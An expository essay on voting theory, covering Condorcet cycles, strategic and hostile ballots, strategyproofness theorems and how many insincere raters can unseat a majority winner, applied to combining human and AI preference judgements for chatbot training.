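# Majority choice with insincere raters: voting theory, evidence, and the combining of human and AI preference judgements

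## Rankings, majorities, cycles and insincere ballots

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' separate opinions into a single decision. It took shape in eighteenth-century France, where the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda disagreed about how to count ballots on which voters rank the candidates. The same methods apply outside elections, wherever several parties rank the same options. For example, companies that build AI language models show people pairs of a model's answers, ask which is better, and train the model on their choices. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out that this training already combines the preferences of people who disagree, but does so opaquely. They argue that developers should choose the method of combining preferences deliberately.

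A *rater* is any person or AI model whose preferences are counted, such as a voter, a person who labels data, or a model that judges other models' answers. A ballot is *sincere* if it states the rater's true ranking and *insincere* otherwise. The damage that insincere ballots do depends heavily on the counting rule.

### Head-to-head majorities and cycles

A *profile* is the full list of rankings, one from each rater. In a head-to-head contest between two options, X beats Y if more raters rank X above Y than rank Y above X, and the difference between the two counts is X's margin. An option that beats every other option head-to-head is the *majority winner*, which most of the literature calls the Condorcet winner.

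A profile can have no majority winner at all. Condorcet noticed this, and three raters are enough to show it:

| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Raters 1 and 3 place A above B, raters 1 and 2 place B above C, and raters 2 and 3 place C above A. So A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, and the majorities form a *cycle*. Each rater's ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when the rankings are combined. Whichever option the group picks, two of the three raters would have preferred the same other option. Cycles are uncommon in recorded elections, but insincere raters can create them.

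### Six rules

*Plurality* looks only at first places, and the option with the most of them wins. Britain elects its members of parliament this way.

The *Borda count* gives an option one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot, and elects the option with the highest total. With four options, a first place is worth three points and a last place is worth none. An option's total equals the number of votes it collects across all its head-to-head contests, so large wins count for more than narrow ones.

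*Instant-runoff voting*, which Americans often call ranked-choice voting, removes the option with the fewest first places, transfers each of its ballots to the remaining option ranked highest on that ballot, and repeats until one option remains. The count can stop as soon as an option holds more than half of the first places.

A *Condorcet rule* is any rule that always elects the majority winner when the reported ballots contain one. Such rules differ only in what they do when no majority winner exists, and Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Split Cycle*, give exact definitions of three that matter here:

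- *Copeland* scores each option by the number of contests it wins minus the number it loses, and elects the highest score. Margins play no part.
- *Maximin* (also called minimax) finds each option's worst defeat and elects the option whose worst defeat is smallest.
- *Ranked pairs* sorts all the head-to-head results from the largest margin to the smallest and locks them in one at a time, skipping any result that would complete a cycle with those already locked. The option at the top of the finished ranking wins.

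*Conquering the Multiverse* (2025) explains that one reason to use ranked pairs is that near-identical options do not hurt each other's chances of winning. Conitzer and colleagues expect this property to matter for chatbots, where two candidate answers will often be almost the same.

### A majority winner can lose among honest raters

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* opens with a group of 21 people who rank four options. Every ballot is sincere.

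| Number of raters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

The rules give three different answers.

| Rule | Count | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | First places: A 8, B 7, C 6, D 0 | A |
| Borda count | Points: B 44, C 38, A 24, D 20 | B |
| Instant-runoff | D goes out, then C; B then leads A by 13 to 8 | B |
| Copeland, maximin, ranked pairs | C beats A 13–8, B 11–10 and D 14–7 | C |

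C is the majority winner, but it loses under half of these rules even though nobody has lied. Plurality does worst, electing A, which 13 of the 21 raters rank last and which loses all its head-to-head contests. So a majority winner's defeat is not by itself evidence that anyone has misreported.

Whether C should win is disputed, as it was between Condorcet and Borda. Condorcet argued that replacing C with any other option would displease more raters than it would please. Borda's supporters answer that C beats B by only one vote, and that all the raters prefer B to D but not all of them prefer C to D.

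The mathematician Donald Saari has sharpened that answer with one of Condorcet's own examples, which has 81 voters. A beats B by 41 to 40 and beats C easily, yet the Borda count puts B ahead of A by 109 points to 101. Saari observes that 33 of the ballots split into balanced cycles like the three-rater one above, and holds that balanced cycles should cancel out. Of the remaining 48 ballots, 28 rank B first and A second and 20 do the reverse, so B should win. But Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proved that no Condorcet rule can let such ballots cancel, so anyone who accepts Saari's principle must accept that the majority winner will sometimes lose. A defender of Condorcet can reply that B wins the Borda count even though 41 people preferred A to B and only 40 preferred B to A. The dispute is unresolved, and both sides have to deal with some insincere ballots.

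### What happens inside a cycle

The Condorcet rules gave the same result for the 21 raters because a majority winner existed. Conitzer and colleagues give a case without one. Of 23 raters, four rank A > B > C, four A > C > B, nine B > C > A, four C > A > B, and two C > B > A. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The Borda count elects C, and instant-runoff elects A. Ranked pairs locks in C over A, then B over C, and skips A's one-vote win over B, so B wins. Maximin also elects B, because B's only defeat is the narrowest of the three. Under Copeland all three tie, since each has one win and one loss.

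With three options, ties aside, maximin and ranked pairs always agree, because both in effect discard the weakest majority in any cycle. With four or more, they can disagree. Maximin can even elect an option that loses every head-to-head contest, if the losses are narrow. Holliday and Pacuit note that ranked pairs never does this.

### How an insincere ballot works

In the example with 21 raters, suppose the seven who rank the options B, D, C, A want to stop C from winning. They cannot help B against C, because all seven already rank B higher and C still wins that contest by 11 to 10. But they can rank C below A. Ranking a strong rival lower than one sincerely would, to help a favourite, is called *burial*.

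If the seven swap their last two places and report B, D, A, C, then A beats C by 15 to 6. B still beats A, and C still beats B, so the majorities now form a cycle and the reported ballots have no majority winner. Maximin elects B, whose worst defeat is by one vote, while C's is by nine. Ranked pairs also elects B, and Copeland leaves B and C tied with two wins and one loss each. All seven get an outcome at least as good as C, and maximin and ranked pairs give them B, their first choice. Theorists call it *coalitional manipulation* when a group misreports together and every member prefers the new outcome.

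The limit on these seven raters applies to any raters who prefer B to the majority winner. Their sincere ballots already rank B above the winner, so insincere ballots cannot help B any more in that contest. To unseat the majority winner under a Condorcet rule, they must make it lose to a third option, and the outcome then depends on how the rule breaks the resulting cycle.

Raters can also rank an acceptable option higher than they truly do, to stop a worse one from winning. This is called *compromising*. Holliday and Pacuit use as an example a simplified version of the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, which used instant-runoff voting. Of 100 voters, 37 rank Republican, Democrat, Progressive; 29 rank Democrat, Progressive, Republican; and 34 rank Progressive, Democrat, Republican. The Democrat would beat the Progressive by 66 to 34 and the Republican by 63 to 37 one-on-one, but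 has the fewest first places and is eliminated first, so the Progressive wins. If the 37 Republican supporters had put the Democrat first, the Democrat would have won immediately instead of the Progressive, their last choice.

In that case insincere ballots elect a majority winner who would otherwise have lost. Burial can do the same. In a five-voter example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Borda count elects C by 10 points to 9 over A, although A beats every other option by three votes to two. If one of A's supporters moves C from second place to last, C drops to 8 points and A wins. So insincere voting does not necessarily produce a bad result. Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees go further and argue that compromising is not objectionable in itself, since the voter really prefers the compromise option to the one that would otherwise win.

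### Settling a conflict or finding an answer

All of this treats ballots as statements of what raters want. If some diners want the Chinese restaurant and others the Indian one, neither group is mistaken, and the purpose of the vote is to settle their conflict fairly. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for two options, majority rule is the only method that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and ensures that a vote changed in an option's favour never hurts that option and breaks any tie in its favour. Majority rule also leaves the fewest people on the losing side. But if some people have much more at stake than others, weighting each vote by the voter's stake produces more total benefit.

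Other votes are meant to find a correct answer, such as whether a defendant committed a crime or whether a technology is safe. Condorcet proved his jury theorem for votes of this kind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* discusses it alongside his discovery of cycles. The theorem applies when a question has two possible answers, each rater is right with the same probability *p*, greater than one half but less than 1, and the raters' errors are independent. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single rater, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows.

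With three raters, the majority is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). If *p* is 0.6, this is about 65%, and with 101 raters it rises to about 98%. If *p* is below one half, the theorem's conclusion reverses, and adding enough raters makes a wrong verdict nearly certain.

Both assumptions are hard to meet. Raters who read the same misleading evidence will make the same mistakes, and research on this dependence suggests that, under realistic conditions, the majority's reliability levels off short of certainty as more raters are added.

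Voters who share a goal may not vote honestly either. A vote changes the outcome only when the other votes fall one short of the rule's threshold, and that pattern of votes is evidence about the right choice. If conviction requires a unanimous jury, one juror's vote matters only when all the others have voted guilty, which is strong evidence of guilt. A juror who privately leans towards innocence may then reasonably vote to convict, even though all the jurors want only the correct verdict.

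Votes comparing two chatbot answers can belong to either kind of count. Raters express a preference when they say which tone they like, and judge a fact when they say which answer contains the right date. A minority has a claim to be heard on tone, but no claim to have a wrong date accepted.

### Three sources of false reports

A *strategic* rater wants a favourite to win and misreports when that helps. Dasgupta and Maskin (2019), in *Elections and Strategic Voting*, argue that this matters because distorted ballots produce distorted outcomes, and because voters face a heavy burden if they must work out everyone else's plans as well as their own views. Since strategic raters respond to incentives, the natural remedy is a rule under which misreporting does not help them.

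Conitzer and colleagues show how much the rule for combining scores can matter. Three people score a chatbot's answer from 0 to 10. One thinks it deserves a 3 and the other two think it deserves a 6. If the system averages the scores, honest reports give 5, but the first rater can lower the result to 4 by reporting 0. If the system takes the median, the result is 6 either way. The median is *strategyproof* here, meaning that no rater can gain by misreporting, as long as each wants only to bring the group's score closer to the score they think is right. When there are three or more options and raters may rank them in any order, no rule is strategyproof unless it lets one rater decide the outcome alone.

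Even the median protects only against false scores, not against duplicate accounts. If the critic opens two more accounts and enters their honest score of 3 from each, the median falls from 6 to 3. Preventing this calls for identity checks, which are separate from the design of the voting rule.

A *hostile* rater wants the group to choose badly, and a voting rule cannot change that by rewarding honesty. Computer scientists have long faced the same problem in networks where some machines, called Byzantine, may behave arbitrarily. Melnyk, Wang and Wattenhofer (2018), in *Byzantine Preferential Voting*, extend this work to rankings. They assume a limit on the number of attackers rather than trying to change their motives. As long as fewer than one third of the participants are hostile, their procedure guarantees that whenever all honest participants rank X above Y, the final ranking does too.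 They also show how closely any such procedure can approximate the ranking the honest participants would have reached on their own.

The one-third limit applies when participants exchange ballots among themselves and have no trusted official to count them. In that setting, three machines cannot reach agreement if one of them is faulty. With a central counter, the limits are different and depend on the voting rule and on how close the honest vote was.

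Some raters are not trying to influence the outcome, but they click through without reading or all make the same mistake. Independent carelessness is the mildest of the problems with raters, because random errors tend to cancel as more raters are added. Adding raters does not fix errors they share. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if everyone copies a few opinion leaders, the group is no more reliable than those few. The remedy is to find raters who err in different ways, or to stop counting copies as separate votes. Conitzer and colleagues raise the second option, asking whether AI developers should give less weight to evaluators who influence one another, which would not be allowed in a democratic election.

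The jury calculation gives very different results for these cases. If 101 independent raters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If 20 of them are replaced by people who toss a coin, the figure falls to about 95%. If those 20 are instead replaced by hostile raters who know the right answer and always vote against it, the majority is right only about a third of the time. If all 101 copy one rater from the original group, the majority is right 60% of the time, and adding another thousand copyists doesn't change that.

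It is seldom possible to tell from a ballot alone why it differs from the rater's true ranking. A rater whose true ranking is B, D, C, A but who submits B, D, A, C may be trying to elect B, trying to spoil the result, or not paying attention to the last two places. The ballot is counted the same way in all three cases, so anyone choosing a remedy needs other evidence, such as who the raters are, what they stand to gain, and whether their mistakes favour the same options.

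## When honest reporting is each rater's best choice

### Two options

With only two options, majority voting gives raters no reason to lie. If a rater who prefers B to A votes for A, B loses a vote and A gains one, which can make B lose but can never make B win. The same is true for any group whose members all prefer B, and under any rule where an extra vote never hurts an option, such as one that keeps the current policy unless two thirds vote to change it.

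The argument works only if the vote decides nothing beyond the choice between A and B. Suppose three raters with the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B hold a knockout in which A meets B and the winner meets C. If all are honest, A beats B and then loses to C, which rater 1 ranks last. If rater 1 instead votes for B in the first round, B beats both A and C, and rater 1 gets a second choice rather than a third. A rater can therefore gain by lying even when every vote compares just two options. People who compare pairs of chatbot answers may face a similar incentive, since developers combine many such comparisons to score answers that those people never saw.

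### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

When three or more options can win, every rule that most people would accept lets some rater gain by lying under at least one combination of preferences. Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson conjectured this in 1961, and the philosopher Allan Gibbard (1973) and the economist Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved it independently.

The theorem concerns rules that accept any ranking from any rater, always elect exactly one option, use no randomness, and give at least three options some way to win. Any such rule that is strategyproof is a dictatorship, meaning that the same rater's favourite among the options that can win always wins.

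The idea of the proof is easiest to see with two raters, in a version by Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg. For a given ballot from rater 1, rater 2's *menu* is the set of options that rater 2 could elect by some ballot. Under a strategyproof rule, rater 2 must always get the best option on the menu, since otherwise rater 2 could do better with a false ballot. With a little more work, one can show that the menu always includes rater 1's favourite and depends on nothing else in rater 1's ballot, and that an option wins if both raters rank it first.

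Now suppose rater 1's favourite is A, and the menu includes A and B but not C. Let rater 1's true ranking be A, C, B, and let rater 2 rank C first and B second. C is off the menu, so B wins. But if rater 1 had also ranked C first, C would have won, and rater 1 prefers C to B. A partial menu therefore always gives somebody a reason to lie, so the menu must hold either rater 1's favourite alone or every option. A similar argument shows that the same case must hold whatever rater 1's favourite is. Rater 1 is the dictator if the menu always holds only the favourite, and rater 2 is the dictator if it always holds every option. The result extends to larger groups by induction.

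Changing the form of the ballot does not remove the incentive to misreport. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived the theorem from a broader result about *game forms*, procedures in which each participant picks an action and the actions together determine the outcome. Only trivial game forms guarantee every participant, whatever their preferences, an action that is best no matter what the others do. Scoring candidates out of ten, for example, still gives voters a reason to exaggerate. Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule*, describe a voter who thinks one candidate deserves 8 and the other 7. If the highest total wins, that voter does better to give them 10 and 1.

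Under the theorem, a rule is manipulable if one rater could gain by misreporting in just one profile. The theorem doesn't establish how often such profiles occur or how much a rater would have to know about the other ballots to exploit them.

### Rules that use chance

Choosing the winner by lottery partly avoids this problem. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, considered rules that turn a profile of rankings into a probability of winning for each option. Such a rule is strategyproof if an honest ballot always gives a rater the best expected result, however strongly the rater feels about each option. Gibbard showed that every strategyproof rule of this kind is a lottery over rules of two types. A *unilateral* rule lets only one rater affect the outcome, and a *duple* rule confines the outcome to two fixed options. Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness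 of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, extended the result from rankings to any procedure with finitely many options, participants and actions.

Electing the first choice on a randomly drawn ballot is a lottery over unilateral rules, and holding a majority vote between two randomly drawn options is a lottery over duple rules. Neither method gives anyone a reason to lie, but both often fail to elect the majority winner. In the simplified Burlington election, the Democrat would beat both rivals one-on-one but is the first choice of only 29 of the 100 voters, so a random ballot elects the Democrat 29% of the time. It elects the Republican, whom 63 voters rank last, 37% of the time.

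A random pair does better in Burlington, where it elects the Democrat two times in three. But with *m* options, the majority winner is in the pair with probability 2/*m*, which is only 20% when there are ten. Every rater may also prefer some third option to both members of the pair. Gibbard proved in 1977 that lotteries over dictators are the only strategyproof rules that never elect an option when all raters prefer another.

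A random ballot might be tolerable for choosing among chatbot answers to thousands of separate prompts, because each view would win roughly in proportion to its support. It is harder to defend for a single policy decision, because the group decides only once and is then bound by the result.

### When every profile has a majority winner

Gibbard and Satterthwaite assumed that any profile can occur. If instead every profile under consideration, true or reported, has a majority winner and the rule elects it, a short proof shows that no rater can gain by misreporting, and no group can misreport in a way that benefits all its members.

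Let A be the majority winner when everyone is honest. Suppose a group of raters who all prefer B to A submit false ballots while everyone else stays honest. The group's honest ballots already ranked B above A, so their false ballots cannot reduce the number of ballots that rank A above B. A therefore still beats B, and B cannot be the majority winner. The same is true of every other option that the whole group prefers to A, so the group cannot get an outcome that all its members like better.

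Campbell and Kelly (2003), in *A strategy-proofness characterization of majority rule*, call this the folk theorem and add a converse. The converse covers all profiles of strict rankings that have a majority winner, for an odd number of raters greater than one and a finite list of at least three options. Any rule for these profiles that is strategyproof, has no dictator and lets every option win in at least one profile always elects the majority winner. Plurality, the Borda count and instant-runoff voting sometimes elect another option, so raters can manipulate them even when every profile has a majority winner.

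Most of the proof shows that an option must win if more than half the raters rank it first. Given that result, suppose the rule sometimes fails to elect the majority winner A. Among all such failures, take one in which as many raters as possible rank A first, and say the rule elects B there. More than half the raters prefer A to B, but fewer than half rank A first, so at least one rater prefers A to B without ranking A first. If that rater moves A to the top, more raters rank A first than in any failure, so the rule must now elect A. The rater has gained by lying, which contradicts strategyproofness.

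The odd number of raters matters. With two raters, a majority winner exists only if both rank the same option first. Within these permitted profiles, even the absurd rule that always elects rater 1's second choice is strategyproof. Rater 1 would prefer their first choice to win, but could get it only by reporting it second. The two raters would then no longer agree on a favourite, so the profile would have no majority winner and would not be permitted.

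Campbell and Kelly published a correction to their paper in 2016. The result as stated here also follows from a more general theorem in Brandt, Lederer and Tausch (2023), *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*, which covers rules that use chance. They consider rules under which each option is certain to win in at least one profile. When the number of raters is odd, the strategyproof ones are exactly those that choose, with fixed odds, between electing the majority winner and letting a randomly drawn rater dictate. A group that wants no dictator, even a random one, is therefore left with the majority winner. For an even number of raters, they obtain the same result by using a fixed extra ranking to break tied contests. If the rule must also prevent manipulation by groups, the only possibilities are dictatorship and electing the majority winner, whether the number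 of raters is odd or even.

### False ballots that create a cycle

The folk theorem's weakness is that it requires the reported profile to have a majority winner too. In the example with 21 raters, C was the majority winner in the true profile, but the seven raters who buried C produced a reported profile with no majority winner, so the theorem does not apply to their move. Campbell and Kelly acknowledge this and point out that a rater cannot tell whether a given ballot keeps the profile within the permitted set without knowing what everyone else will report.

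A rule must still pick a winner when there is a cycle, and whichever option it picks, some rater can gain by lying. If the rule elects A with the three raters from the knockout example, rater 2, whose ranking is B, C, A, gets the worst outcome. By reporting C first, rater 2 gives C two of the three first places, which makes C the majority winner. If the rule elects B or C instead, the rater who ranks that option last can do the same. Raters can also gain by creating a cycle. If the rule breaks this one in favour of A, a rater whose true ranking is A, C, B gains by ranking C last, because honest ballots would have elected C.

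Campbell and Kelly report that for every rule that accepts all ballots and elects the majority winner whenever there is one, some profile *with* a majority winner allows a single rater to gain by lying. Brandt and colleagues show that, for an odd number of raters, adding one profile to those with a majority winner can rule out every rule except random dictatorship. In their example, three raters form the familiar cycle and the others cancel out in pairs. An extra profile is harmless if it differs from every profile with a majority winner in at least two ballots, because no single rater can then move between it and one of those profiles by changing a ballot.

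Declaring "no result" when the ballots form a cycle doesn't solve the problem either, because no result is also an outcome. In a policy vote, it usually means keeping the current policy, so anyone who prefers the current policy to A has a reason to create a cycle.

For ratings of text or policy, the true rankings may well have a majority winner, since cycles are uncommon in recorded elections. But the theorem also requires limits on which rankings raters can report, and in practice they can report any ranking they like.

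### Options on a line

Sometimes the options have a structure that rules out cycles. The best-known case is *single-peaked* preferences, which the economist Duncan Black described in 1948. The options lie along a line, each rater has a favourite point on it, and of any two options on the same side of that point, the rater prefers the nearer. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) notes that this is a natural assumption when a group votes on a number.

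Suppose five people are setting the length of a chatbot's answers, and their favourite lengths are 50, 100, 150, 300 and 400 words. The median, 150, is the majority winner because the three people who want 50, 100 and 150 words prefer it to any longer length, and the three who want 150, 300 and 400 prefer it to any shorter one.

The median is also strategyproof. The person who wants 300 words would like a longer limit, but reporting 1,000 leaves the median at 150, and reporting anything below 150 lowers it. Colluding with the person who wants 400 doesn't help either, because both already want limits above the median.

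Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the median is one of a family of strategyproof rules for options on a line. Others choose the smallest favourite or the largest. Campbell and Kelly use these rules to show what their own theorem adds. Suppose the options are short, medium and long answers. Two raters put medium first, and a third ranks long first, short second and medium last. Choosing the shortest favourite gives medium, but the third rater can get short by reporting it as the favourite. Medium is the majority winner with or without the lie, so the third rater would gain nothing by lying under a rule that elects the majority winner.

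That rater's preferences are not single-peaked, but they are plausible, since someone may want either a full explanation or a single line. An organiser can make ballots look single-peaked by asking only for a number, but this doesn't change what people want. If the other two raters favour short and medium, the median of the honest reports is medium, and the third rater can again do better by asking for short.

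Single-peakedness is sufficient to prevent cycles but not necessary. *Condorcet Domains, Median Graphs and the Single-Crossing Property* (Puppe and Slinko, 2018) restates the exact condition, which Amartya Sen found in 1966. Suppose each rater's ranking must come from a fixed list. The majorities never form a cycle if and only if, among any three options, there is one that the rankings on the list never put first of the three, or one they never put second, or one they never put third. Single-peaked rankings meet this condition because the middle option of any three on the line is never ranked last. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that Donald Trump in 2016 is an example of another way to meet it, because voters ranked him first or last of three candidates but never second.

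We can also line up the raters instead of the options. Essay markers, for example, might be arranged from those who care most about accuracy to those who care most about style. If, for any two essays, everyone who prefers the first stands on one side of everyone who prefers the second, the markers' preferences are *single-crossing*. With an odd number of markers, the middle marker's ranking then matches the majority result for every pair of essays.

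These conditions fit some decisions much better than others. Single-peaked preferences are a reasonable guess for a tax rate, a spending level or a word limit, because the options lie on a line. Options judged on overall writing quality may not, because a reader may weigh accuracy, tone and length together, and a policy package also has several parts. Adding dimensions quickly weakens the condition until it rules out little or nothing. Under one definition that Elkind and colleagues study, every possible profile of up to 2^(2^(*d*−1)) options is single-peaked in *d* dimensions, so the condition excludes nothing with up to four options in two dimensions or up to sixteen in three.

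Taking the median separately on each dimension is strategyproof if each rater's preferences on one dimension do not depend on the others. It may not be if, for example, a rater's ideal length depends even slightly on the tone. Border and Jordan proved that, for a standard class of preferences that allows such dependence, any strategyproof rule that always selects a unanimous favourite is a dictatorship.

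### Dasgupta and Maskin's case for majority rule

Dasgupta and Maskin also restrict raters to a fixed list of rankings. They look for a rule that is strategyproof against groups, treats all raters alike and all options alike, produces one winner except in rare ties, and never elects an option when everyone prefers another. The rule must also satisfy *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, meaning that the winner stays the same if some of the losing options drop out. Electing the majority winner meets all these conditions exactly when the list cannot produce a cycle. Any rule that meets them all on some list must elect the majority winner there.

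To prove the second claim, suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B and the rule elects B. Because the rule treats all options alike and all raters alike, it must elect A when 60% prefer B. But then a third of B's supporters could elect B by pretending to prefer A, since this would recreate the original 60–40 split. They would gain by lying, so with two options the rule must follow the majority. Now suppose there are more options and the rule elects B although most raters prefer A to B. If every option except A and B drops out, B still wins by independence, which contradicts the two-option result.

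The result depends heavily on independence, which is also the most disputed condition. Suppose 45 raters rank A, C, B and 55 rank B, A, C. The Borda count elects A by 145 points to B's 110, but if C drops out, B wins by 55 to 45. A supporter of the Borda count can reply that C's position was informative, since it suggests that the 45 feel more strongly about the choice between A and B. In a 2019 draft, Dasgupta and Maskin themselves dropped the condition for three options. If each option comes second in some ranking on the list, only majority rule and the Borda count can then meet the remaining conditions. The Borda count meets them on the list of the three rankings in Condorcet's cycle, where majority rule fails. Maskin has since called independence "unjustifiably stringent" in *A Resolution of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, partly because it prevents a rule from responding to how strongly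 people feel. Using a weaker version and some other conditions, but not strategyproofness, he derives the Borda count.

The argument so far also assumes that liars choose their false rankings from the list. Dasgupta and Maskin think this makes sense when people vote on how much of a public service to fund, because the organiser can ask each person for an amount and use the median. They consider it unrealistic for presidential elections, where nobody knows in advance which rankings voters might hold. So they also allow voters to submit any false ranking. When the reported rankings have no majority winner, their rule picks at random from the *Smith set*, the smallest group of options that each beat every option outside it.

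This protects the majority winner A only if the lottery deters people from misreporting. To unseat A, a group must make it lose or tie against some other option. At least one member must truly prefer A to that option, since otherwise the group's honest ballots would already have counted against A. The lottery always includes such an option, so at least one member risks a result they like less than A. Dasgupta and Maskin assume that any such risk, however small, deters that member.

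Brandt (2015), in *Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness*, reaches a similar result for rules that may declare a tie. One such rule elects the majority winner if there is one and otherwise declares every option tied. It is strategyproof if raters count one set of winners as better than another only when nothing in the first is worse than anything in the second. This cautious attitude suits raters who have no idea how the tie will be broken.

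The example with 21 raters shows why this caution matters. After the seven bury C, the Smith set contains all four options, so each has a one-in-four chance. If the seven value B at 10, D at 7, C at 5 and A at 0, the lottery is worth 5.5 to them on average, compared with 5 for the certainty of C, so a rater who maximises the average will lie. If they instead value D at 8 and C at 7, the lottery is worth 6.25, which is less than the 7 they get from C, so honesty is better. The lottery may also elect D, which all 21 raters rank below B. Maximin and ranked pairs avoid that, but they elect B with certainty, so the seven get their favourite without risk.

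## How many insincere raters can unseat a majority winner

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that, in some profile, a rater can gain by lying. Anyone running a real vote also needs to know how many raters would have to lie to unseat the majority winner. On the same set of ballots, that number can be three under one rule and 42 under another, and under some rules no number of liars is enough.

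### One profile under four rules

Chris Benham devised the following example, which appears in Smith (2008), *"Burial" strategy in Condorcet methods*. There are 100 raters and three options.

| Number of raters | True ranking |
|---|---|
| 46 | A, B, C |
| 44 | B, A, C |
| 5 | C, A, B |
| 5 | C, B, A |

A beats B by 51 to 49, and both beat C by 90 to 10, so A is the majority winner. If everyone is honest, A wins under all four rules below. For each rule, the table shows the smallest number of insincere raters, drawn from the 49 who prefer B to A, who can make B win outright while everyone else stays honest.

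| Rule | Honest count | Lie | Count after the lie | Liars needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | A 141, B 139, C 20 | B, A, C raters report B, C, A | A 138, B 139, C 23 | 3 |
| Maximin | Worst defeats: A none, B by 2, C by 80 | B, A, C raters report B, C, A | Worst defeats: A by 4, B by 2, C by 80 | 42 |
| Instant-runoff | A 46, B 44, C 10; then A 51, B 49 | Any | A still wins | No number works |
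| Plurality | A 46, B 44, C 10 | C, B, A raters report B, C, A | A 46, B 47, C 7 | 3 |

Under the Borda count, each rater who buries A moves one point from A to C. A leads B by two points, so two buriers produce a tie at 139 and a third puts B ahead. If all 44 bury A, B wins with 139 points to A's 97 and C's 64.

Maximin is much harder to manipulate here because burial doesn't change A's 51–49 win over B. B's supporters have to make A lose to C by more than B loses to A, and A starts 80 votes ahead of C. Forty buriers tie that contest at 50–50. With 41, C beats A by 51–49, so A's and B's worst defeats are equal. With 42, C beats A by 52–48, and B wins because its worst defeat is the smallest. It also takes 42 buriers to elect B under ranked pairs, which then locks in B over C and C over A and skips A over B. Copeland counts only wins and losses, so B's supporters can at best force a three-way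 tie.

Instant-runoff ignores the order of A and C on a ballot that ranks B first while B is still in the count, so burial has no effect. No other lie works either. B cannot beat A in a final round, because 51 raters prefer A and none of them wants to help B. B could therefore win only if A were eliminated in the first round. That cannot happen, because 46 raters put A first and the other 54 ballots cannot give both B and C at least 46 first-place votes.

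Burial is useless under plurality too, but compromising works. If three of the raters who rank C, B, A vote for B instead of C, B wins 47 to 46.

Wang, Cuff and Kulkarni, in *Condorcet Methods are Less Susceptible to Strategic Voting*, offer a general explanation for the gap between three liars and 42. They study near-ties among three options, where a single ballot could change the winner. Under the Borda count and plurality, every such near-tie is, or is right beside, a case where some rater can gain by lying. Under Condorcet rules, a lie can help only when the ballots are close to forming a cycle. If A is barely ahead of B and C is well behind both, no rater who prefers B can gain by lying. In Benham's example, A and B are almost level, but it takes 41 false ballots to produce a cycle.

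All these counts assume that no rater lies to get a result they like less. Hostile raters, or raters who have sold their votes, might do so. If two of the 46 raters who rank A, B, C report B, A, C instead, B beats A by 51 to 49 and wins under all four rules. Under the Borda count, one of them is enough, because reporting B, C, A cuts A to 139 points and lifts B to 140. So instant-runoff fully protects A here from raters who want B, but not from raters who would vote against their own preferences.

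### When a majority winner is safe

The same reasoning yields general tests for whether a majority winner is safe. *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (Durand, 2025) gives one for instant-runoff. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) gives three for Condorcet rules, one of them from Durand's earlier work with Fabien Mathieu and Ludovic Noirie. A majority winner that passes a test wins under the rules listed beside it, and no group of any size that prefers another option can change the result by lying.

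In the table, *n* is the number of raters, N(A > d) is the number who rank A above d, and N(A > d, e) is the number who rank A above both d and e. The first three formulas must hold for every rival d and every other option e. Σ means the sum over all such e.

| A is a… | Formula | Rules it protects | A in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant winner | N(A > d, e) > *n*/2 | Every Condorcet rule | 46 is below 50: fails |
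| Set-safe winner | [N(A > d) − *n*/2] + Σ min(0, N(A > d, e) − *n*/2) > 0 | Kemeny, Baldwin, Nanson | 1 − 4 = −3: fails |
| Pair-safe winner | N(A > d, e) > N(d > A) | Maximin, ranked pairs, Schulze, Young | 46 is below 49: fails |
| Super winner | In every set of *k* options that includes A, with *k* at least 2, more than *n*/*k* raters rank A first | Instant-runoff | 46 > 33.3, 51 > 50, 90 > 50: passes |

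The pair-safe condition comes from maximin. Raters who prefer d to A cannot increase d's support against A, which is already N(d > A). To elect d, they must lower A's support against some third option e to that level. The most they can do is to all rank e above A. A's support against e then comes only from raters who honestly rank A above both d and e. If there are more than N(d > A) of these raters, the attempt fails.

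A would become pair-safe if just two of the 44 raters changed their minds and honestly ranked A, B, C. Then 48 raters would rank A above both rivals, and 47 would prefer B to A. Unseating A under maximin would take 44 buriers, but only 42 would be available. Under the Borda count, A would lead by only six points, so seven buriers could still unseat A.

A resistant winner A meets a stricter standard. For any two other options d and e, more than half the raters rank A above both, so A still beats e even if everyone who prefers d to A misreports their ranking. A therefore remains the majority winner on the reported ballots, and it makes no difference how a Condorcet rule handles cycles.

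The set-safe condition lies between these two and suits rules that add margins together. Kemeny's rule elects the top option of the ranking that disagrees least with the ballots. Baldwin's rule repeatedly removes the option with the lowest Borda score, and Nanson's removes every option with a below-average score. Under such rules, several small defeats can together outweigh one large win. The formula therefore compares A's surplus over d with the total of the shortfalls that d's supporters could create for A against other options.

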